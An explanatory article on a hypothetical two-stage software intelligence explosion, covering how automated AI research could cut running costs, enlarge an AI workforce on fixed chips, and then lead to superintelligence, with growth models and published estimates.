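# A two-stage software intelligence explosion: cheaper AI labour first, superintelligence second

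## What a two-stage software intelligence explosion is

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI software and so speed up AI progress, while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. In the first stage of the two-stage version, AI comes to need far less computing power to run without becoming much more capable, so a company can run an enormous number of AI researchers of roughly human ability on the chips it already has. In the second stage, either those AI researchers design systems far more capable than any human, or the company produces one in a much larger training run.

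The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any human. Good concluded that it "could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that this conclusion requires each machine to build a successor that is itself better at building successors. Good plainly had cleverer machines in mind, but a machine that thinks just as well on a tenth of the hardware is also a better machine, and the two-stage scenario depends on that less obvious kind of improvement.

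Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out a version in which only the machines' speed changes. Suppose AI takes over the work of making chips faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs doing this work then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Ord finds the model instructive but lists several obstacles. Chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going, physics sets a limit somewhere, and a factory can only bring out a new generation of chips so quickly.

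### Why software alone might do it

Software here means nearly everything in AI development apart from the chips, including the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the "scaffolding", which is code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion could happen often point to hardware, because chip factories are slow to build even with clever design. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson respond that AI could become dramatically more capable on existing chips through software improvements alone.

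In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, note that a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. According to Ord, replacing the lithography machines that print today's finest chips takes decades, a better method for pretraining (the first and largest phase of training a model) takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds.

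The software loop is fast, but it still takes time. The loops that take seconds affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good, and Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the software loop with the loops that run through chips, and all of them have time lags.

Eth and Davidson hold the supply of chips constant to see what software progress could do alone, though the supply is expected to keep growing. They add that growth in hardware would make an explosion more likely than their analysis implies.

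### Running a system and training one

An AI developer uses its computing power, or compute, for experiments, for training AI systems and for running them. To train a system, the developer feeds a neural network huge amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The developer can then copy the finished system freely, but running the copies takes additional compute because each one occupies chips for as long as it works.

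Software can save compute in two ways. Runtime efficiency, also called inference efficiency, is how much AI work of a given quality a trained system produces per unit of compute. Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run an image recogniser of constant quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. The compute needed to train one fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Both rates imply that efficiency doubled every fifteen or sixteen months.

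A tenfold gain in runtime efficiency lets a developer run ten times as many copies of an AI system on the same chips, with each copy as capable as before. A tenfold gain in training efficiency lets the developer either train the same system with a tenth of the compute or train a more capable one with the same compute as before.

That choice is the reason for the concept of effective compute, which Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If 2025 algorithms get as much out of one arithmetic operation as 2020 algorithms got out of ten, a 2025 training run has ten times the effective compute of a 2020 run on identical chips. In the two-stage scenario the chips are fixed, so a "much larger training run" has to get most of its extra effective compute from better software, though a company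 could also move chips to training from other work.

Some improvements have little to do with either kind of efficiency. Eth and Davidson call these capability improvements and give the example of training language models on human feedback, which turned programs that only continued a text into useful assistants. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since a gain in training efficiency becomes a gain in capability once someone uses it to train a bigger system.

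The scenario begins with full automation of AI research, when AI can do every task in AI research and development without human labour. Eth and Davidson picture systems that could stand in for any remote worker at a leading AI company. The scenario ends with superintelligence, which Davidson defines as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at practically every cognitive task. Chan and colleagues think AI could be superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

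### An explosion of labour

People who model the feedback loop mathematically have mostly modelled AI getting cheaper. Ord takes as an example a 2026 paper by Davidson and others, which starts from AI that does research as well as a human and tracks a single quantity, its computational efficiency. The amount of AI labour is then just

AI labour = compute × efficiency.

If AI systems become twice as efficient to run, the same amount of compute can run twice as many AI researchers. This larger workforce then works on the next doubling in efficiency. Whether the doublings speed up or slow down depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

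The AI systems in this model become more efficient but never smarter, so Ord says it really describes an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. The modellers had a decent reason to use efficiency instead, because it can be measured, whereas nobody knows what unit to measure intelligence in. Even in chess, the shape of progress depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the standard Elo rating, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

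Ord's distinction allows for two stages. If a labour explosion can happen in a model where ability never changes, it could in principle come before the rise in ability. Ord does not argue for that order, and one of the paper's remarks counts somewhat against it. The AI researchers could also work at any time on making AI more intelligent, and the best path presumably combines this with work on efficiency. Ord therefore treats the efficiency model as something like a lower bound on what might happen.

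A labour explosion could also end without producing superintelligence. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems where a computer can check the answer. Ord suspects that performance might level off on problems with no clean way to score an answer, however much effective compute a developer has.

### The sequence in four steps

Spelled out, the scenario runs as follows.

1. AI automates AI research. Human researchers are no longer necessary for any part of the work, although a company may keep them on to supervise.
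2. Running costs fall. The AI researchers look for ways to get the same work out of less compute, and runtime efficiency climbs, perhaps by several orders of magnitude.
3. The AI workforce grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's chips can at first run the equivalent of 100,000 human researchers. A hundredfold gain in runtime efficiency turns that into 10 million on the same chips.
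4. Superintelligence arrives. Either the enlarged workforce designs much abler systems, or the company puts gains in training efficiency into a run with far more effective compute than any before it.

Falling costs allow a larger workforce, and more researchers should find more savings. This feedback loop is the efficiency stage. The last step is the superintelligence stage.

No published work seems to set out all four steps in this order. The first step is the declared aim of at least one leading company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision. Eth and Davidson argue that shortly after full automation it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Chan and colleagues link the size of this workforce to running costs by modelling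 two cases. In one, every software gain goes into runtime efficiency, and the workforce grows in proportion. In the other, every gain goes into training efficiency, which produces abler researchers instead of more of them. They present these cases as alternative simplifications and do not suggest that one would follow the other.

Davidson came closest to an early statement of this order in 2023, guessing that, unless humanity chose to go slower, superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AGI (AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional). The main reason was the "massive amounts of AI labour" that AGI would make available, enough to multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued similarly in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), that hundreds of millions of human-level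 AIs could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and that vastly superhuman systems would follow. Both accounts put a huge AI workforce before superintelligence, but the workforce is already huge at the start, without a separate period of falling running costs to create it. The claim that costs fall a long way first, while ability hardly changes, is an inference from considering these arguments together.

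### How far automation has come

The first step has begun but is not complete. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Google reports that its staff use AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

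OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, the company's AI agents had run for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work. This ratio measures running time and is a poor guide to how much useful research the agents produce, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had an AI workforce three times the size of its human one. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities.

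Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. On the evidence so far, automation has gone much further in engineering, which is one reason not to extrapolate from the rise from 1% to 26% to a date for 100%. OpenAI observes that as other tasks are automated, the ones hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

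Shares of work also don't translate directly into speed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites an estimate in Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos model that the overall speed-up of the company's research and development was "well short of" a factor of two. The estimate is older than the 26% figure. Individual researchers could still be more than twice as productive, because progress also depends on compute, and some of the extra code may be long-winded or not worth much. METR's note includes a guess that the overall speed-up could reach a factor of two within about a year.

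The cost of running AI already matters at this early stage. In mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth. If the same work took a tenth of the compute, the chips now serving those researchers could run ten times as many agents.

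## How cheaper running costs create a larger AI workforce

As in the model of a labour explosion, AI labour (L) is compute (C) multiplied by runtime efficiency (A):

L = C × A

Here L is the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, and C is the compute a company uses to run its AI researchers. C excludes the chips used for training and experiments, though the company can raise C by moving chips from those uses or from serving customers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same equation with different symbols and compares efficiency gains to population growth.

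Suppose engineers rewrite some code so that a day of AI research takes 20% less chip time. The chips now finish their existing work with a fifth of the day to spare, and the company fills that time by running more copies of the same system, which need no recruiting or training. The workforce grows by 25%, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. In general, cutting the chip time by a fraction f multiplies the workforce by 1 ÷ (1 − f), so a 90% cut gives ten times as many researchers and a 99% cut gives a hundred times as many. Lowering the price charged to customers doesn't add researchers, because it frees no chip time.

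### Counting workers in tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. The size of a company's AI workforce is roughly the number of tokens its chips can generate in a day divided by the number that a day of research takes.

Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens a day. For the other number, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ (half a million) tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The division gives

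10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Allowing a factor of ten either way for the tokens in a researcher-day makes the range 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from *How Many Digital Workers Could OpenAI Deploy?* (2025), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla, published by the research institute Epoch AI. They estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The company had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, while usage figures suggested about 20 trillion. Their median estimate was 19 trillion.

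The number of tokens needed to match a human working day is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million AI workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a human an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

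These estimates don't show that OpenAI could do the work of 7 million or 20 million people today. Denain, Ho and Sevilla count workers only on tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues estimate how many expert-level researchers the chips could run if such systems existed. Benchmark runs of up to eight hours show how much computing models used in that time, which may be less than they would need to match a day of expert work. Both estimates also assume that all of OpenAI's chips run AI workers, including the chips that now serve ChatGPT's users. With a tenth of the chips, Chan and colleagues' central estimate falls to 2 million.

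Their most important assumption is that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's. If they cost more, the workforce shrinks in proportion:

| Running cost compared with today's systems | Central estimate of the workforce | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million |
| 10 times higher | 2 million | 200,000 to 20 million |
| 100 times higher | 200,000 | 20,000 to 2 million |
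| 1,000 times higher | 20,000 | 2,000 to 200,000 |

Even 200,000 researchers would far outnumber the people at the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimated that these companies employed about 10,000 people in total in 2025, including non-researchers. A hundredfold gain in runtime efficiency would then bring the AI workforce back to 20 million.

Some evidence suggests that the first expert-level systems will be expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model through a benchmark was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were getting larger and reasoning at greater length. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) illustrates the usual pattern with a hypothetical programming job that costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. On the fastest recent trends, the price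 falls to $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. If automated researchers follow the same pattern, most of the growth in their numbers would come after full automation, during the efficiency stage. If they are as cheap as Chan and colleagues assume, the workforce would be enormous from the first day and would grow further during the efficiency stage.

### Where the savings come from

A model's internal numbers are called parameters. For every token it writes, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for each parameter it uses, so the work in a task is roughly

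operations = 2 × parameters used × tokens written.

A developer can save chip time by using fewer parameters, writing fewer tokens, or getting more operations per second out of each chip. Denain, Ho and Sevilla assumed that chips running models achieve only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, so the third method could cut chip time by at most a factor of 3 to 20.

**Smaller models.** In distillation, a large model produces worked answers and a developer trains a smaller model to imitate them. A developer can also train a small model on far more text than would be the best use of the training compute, which makes training more expensive but the resulting model cheaper to run. OpenAI reports in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that its small model Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier, at roughly 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine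 times the speed. It doesn't say how much of the gain comes from distillation. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. That would be a serious weakness in a model used for research, which consists largely of new problems.

**Sparse models.** A "mixture of experts" model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic about 18-fold compared with using all of them. An ordinary model could probably perform equally well with fewer than 671 billion parameters, so the real reduction is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), sparse ones offered the best value at moderate and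 high performance, while ordinary ones were still cheaper at the lowest. The sparse models were often newer and had other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

**Lower precision.** Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory and speeds up arithmetic but loses some accuracy. Miessler's *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap* reports that 4-bit numbers keep 95% to 98% of a model's quality with a quarter of the memory. Miessler is a commentator, and the figure is weak evidence of how well a 4-bit model would do at research. Much of the gain may also have been made already. Denain, Ho and Sevilla assumed that OpenAI was already running its models with 4-bit numbers on chips that support them and 8-bit numbers on the rest, and going from four bits to one allows only two more halvings.

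**Faster decoding.** A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the network. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in a single pass. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens in little more time than it normally takes to produce one. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a better draft model raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

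**Better low-level code.** Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. Rewriting them, along with related improvements, cut OpenAI's total cost of serving GPT‑5.6 by 20%. If that gain were independent of the one from faster decoding, the two together would increase the AI workforce by about 44%. OpenAI also improves efficiency by spreading requests more evenly across its chips and storing the results of processing text that an agent sends repeatedly, but it gives no separate figures for these. GPT‑5.6 did much of the work on both the kernels and the draft model, with people leading the process.

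Developers can cut running costs by training models to reason in fewer tokens. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell only about threefold.

Improvements to code and decoding that OpenAI could measure directly produced gains of tens of per cent, while the tenfold savings come mostly from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones. To get those larger savings, a developer usually has to train a new model, which takes compute and time as well as ideas.

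### How fast costs have fallen

Nobody outside the companies can see how much compute a given amount of AI work takes, so researchers mostly estimate it from prices. In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The fastest declines all occurred in the last year of the data, and Cottier and colleagues were unsure they would continue.

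Chan and colleagues cite this work when they say that the current pace of efficiency gains, applied after full automation, would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold over "months or years". "Months" now looks doubtful, because Epoch AI has since criticised its own earlier figures. Those figures left out the extra tokens that reasoning models write, and were probably inflated by companies tuning their models to the benchmarks or by test questions leaking into the training data. Epoch now estimates that running costs fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

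Gundlach and colleagues found the same range using a more careful method. For dates between April 2024 and November 2025, they calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price available. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. On a test of fixing bugs in real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but there was so little data that prices might not have fallen at all.

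Only part of that comes from software, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the rest. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep the profit margin on it thin. Among open-weight models the price fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Hardware of a given performance was also getting about 30% cheaper each year. Taking that out leaves

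4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2,

so software accounts for a gain of about threefold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8 for the science questions.

The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of just the best-value ones, the software gain on the science questions disappeared. They attribute this to many developers pursuing other goals, such as quick responses. Their adjustments also don't account for tuning to benchmarks, so the true figure for useful work could be below three. However, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If newly reached levels of ability get cheaper fastest, the first automated researchers might also get cheaper quickly.

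OpenAI's announcements show how far prices can diverge from costs. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026, the only cost reduction it quantified was a 20% saving from better code, for a different model. If OpenAI's comparison of Luna with the best models of a year earlier uses the new price, Luna's price per task fell overnight from about 30% of theirs to 6%.

Because there is so little price data, Tadepalli combines the software estimate from *The Price of Progress* with three estimates of training efficiency, which differs from running efficiency but may improve at a similar rate. Converted to yearly multiples, the four estimates are 3.2, 2.7, 2.5 and 1.1. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale and leaves out the larger gains that depend on training runs getting bigger. Tadepalli pools the four into an estimate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range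 from 1.5 to 7.5.

If runtime efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold gain takes five years. At 7.5-fold a year it takes a little over two years, and at 1.5-fold about eleven. These rates come from research done mostly by humans, so a two-stage explosion depends on the AI workforce speeding up the gains.

Higher growth estimates often include the effect of adding chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. They multiply a 10-fold yearly gain in runtime efficiency by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the compute available for running models. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. A software-only explosion excludes this growth in compute. The 10-fold gain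 is also partly based on falling prices, which already reflect cheaper chips, so multiplying it by growth in compute counts some of the hardware progress twice. With software alone and the threefold rate, the population grows threefold a year instead of 25-fold.

### More copies or faster copies

AI systems can work around the clock, so about 6.7 million copies working at human speed would do as much as 20 million researchers working eight hours a day. If each copy worked ten times as fast as a human, 670,000 would be enough. The token estimate gives only the total amount of work, which a company could divide among many slower copies or fewer faster ones.

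However, running copies faster reduces a chip's total output. To produce tokens, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each fetch for many copies at once. When fewer copies share the chip, each runs faster, but together they produce fewer tokens. OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of the tradeoff. Its fast mode runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token, so a copy at top speed costs five times as much per hour. If prices reflect chip time, a company that switched its whole workforce to fast mode would have a fifth as many copies and half as much total output.

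A company might still choose to run fewer, faster researchers. Some research steps have to be done in order, for example when the result of one experiment determines the next, and extra copies can't shorten the sequence. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well they can divide, coordinate and combine their work. A company facing that limit would rather have 4 million researchers working at 2.5 times the normal speed than 20 million at normal speed, even though the larger group could do twice as much work if all of it could be done in parallel. Smaller models ease the trade-off because they are usually faster as well as cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a company could let each AI think for longer, or run fewer but more capable systems.

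## How efficiency gains can feed on themselves

The feedback loop between falling costs and a growing AI workforce could speed up or slow down. More researchers make faster progress, but they find the easiest savings first, so each further saving takes more work.

### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Ord describes how recent work applies it to AI, with A standing for efficiency:

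dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how fast efficiency improves. L is the AI workforce, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Ord takes λ to be 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 62%, since 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62.

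The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. Efficiency growth slows for any β above zero unless the number of researchers keeps rising, which is how most fields have kept up their pace.

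After full automation, the workforce grows by itself as efficiency improves, because L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

With the compute C fixed, everything in front of A is constant, so the outcome depends on λ − β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ. The next doubling is also 2^β times as hard, so it takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, meaning the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is 1, the doublings come at regular intervals.

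Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, and the two are equal when β is 1, but they usually differ otherwise. For instance, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05.

### What the equation predicts

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The table compares their case with two others that start at the same pace. The slowest has λ = 0.7 and β = 1, so each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before.

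| Time taken, in months | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Seventh doubling | 0.9 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| All seven (a 128-fold gain) | 16 | 32 | 64 |

In Chan and colleagues' example, after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. By then efficiency has doubled eight or nine times, and the workforce is several hundred times its original size. Two months later the model reaches infinity. Ord reads such infinities as a sign that some factor missing from the model must take over before then.

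The dates depend directly on how long the first doubling takes. If runtime efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, Tadepalli's pooled estimate, the first doubling takes nine months and the tenfold speed-up arrives after nearly three years. A company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers would probably start faster than in either version.

The last column matters for the two-stage scenario because the first stage needs a large workforce, and slowing growth can still produce one. When r is 0.7, there is no explosion, but the workforce still grows more than a hundredfold in a little over five years.

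### Estimating r from past research

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated loop, so estimates of r come from research by humans. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. It follows that

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report used evidence of this kind to argue that a software-only explosion is plausible. They answer the objection that training runs and experiments take time by arguing that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so both could get progressively faster.

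Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared it with estimates of software progress in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error). Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

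The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, which had the highest central estimate, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1. Counting papers also misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses a technique called residual connections that owes a lot to work in computer vision. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r is higher than the estimate.

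Ho and Whitfill had only average growth rates for the speed of progress, so they had to assume that software improved steadily. This may help explain why the average λ across the three fields is 1.40, above the limit of 1 in the usual theory. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But when growth is steady, the ratio of λ to β can be estimated much more reliably than the size of either. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.72 would give the same ratio, and the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example would then take about 23 months instead of 17. Some of the progress attributed to researchers could also have come from their growing supply of compute.

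Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending 3.7-fold, while training efficiency in language models roughly tripled. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, on the reasoning that it takes about two-thirds of the money spent on research. With the growth rates in natural logarithms and the remaining third of the weight on staff, the calculation is

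r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

A more important correction is for compute, because in a software-only explosion labour grows but the compute available for experiments doesn't. If labour provides only a third of the research input, the effective r is a third of λ/β, and the estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, all below the threshold. Researchers disagree, however, about how much a shortage of compute would limit progress. Ho and Whitfill would like to see experiments on this, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software.

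Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Compute and research labour grew together, and some algorithms help only in large training runs, so r may be lower when compute stops growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main phase of training, which could make r higher.

### Training efficiency is the wrong measure

All these estimates of r measure training efficiency, but the equation L = C × A holds only if A is runtime efficiency. If a developer learns to train the same model with a quarter of the compute, its existing AI researchers still need as much compute to run as before. It gets more of them only when it trains an equally capable but smaller model. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown how similar r would be under the two measures.

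The Chinchilla study of 2022, which worked out how best to divide training compute between model size and data, gives a rough conversion from training efficiency to runtime efficiency. A fourfold gain in training efficiency should cut the compute needed to run a model of the same ability by a factor of two to four. The factor of two follows from the study's finding that model size and data should grow in proportion. With a quarter of the training compute, a developer trains a model half the size on half the data, and that model takes half as much compute to run. Two doublings of training efficiency then produce only one doubling of runtime efficiency, so r is half as large.

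OpenAI's old figures for image recognisers fit the higher end of the range, since the compute needed to train them and the compute needed to run them halved at about the same pace. Runtime efficiency also improves through methods that don't reduce training compute, such as running a trained model at lower precision. So r for runtime efficiency could be higher or lower than the published estimates.

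### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to work out how far the loop could go. Davidson and Houlden simulated software progress after full automation, with compute held constant. They ran the model many times, drawing parameter values at random from ranges they found plausible.

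Their measure of progress is broader than runtime efficiency. They count any improvement that helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers as one doubling of "software", even if it makes the systems smarter or faster instead of cheaper. Research also depends on compute for experiments, so they multiply λ by labour's share of the input, α (alpha), which they put at 0.5, giving r = αλ/β. The results depend mainly on three parameters.

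**The initial speed-up.** Full automation could mean replacing each researcher with one AI or with a million. Davidson and Houlden define it as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In their growth model, this makes software progress about 15 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes more, a factor of 5.5, because it doesn't lead to duplicated work. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers that implied a factor of 10 when asked about the total effect and 28 when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

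The estimate of the returns to research effort is a step-by-step adjustment of Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows abler systems | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
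| No larger hardware for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation, assumed for about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is their median, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each step relies heavily on judgement. The first doubles r as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5.

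Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before software reaches its limits. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. They put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴, so training could become roughly 10,000 times more efficient before it matched a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude. They add four to ten more for ways to improve on human learning, since a person sees very little data for the size of the brain, for example, and spends only a small part of life studying any one subject. In their model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. They admit that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. Epoch AI has documented a gain of two orders of magnitude over three years, but hasn't found examples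 of much larger ones.

Davidson and Houlden interpret this estimated limit as how much more capable AI could get with the same training compute. They explicitly don't interpret it as how far costs could fall for the same ability, which the efficiency stage depends on. The estimate therefore doesn't show how cheap a human-level researcher could become.

The simulation gave these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Achieved within one year | Achieved within four months |
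|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress here includes the usual contribution from more compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so achieving three years' worth through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress, or about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, came out three years before the first version of ChatGPT.

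Allowing for retraining time hardly changed the results. When AI's contribution built up gradually before full automation, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose to 32%, probably because that version also used more optimistic values for r and the distance to the limits.

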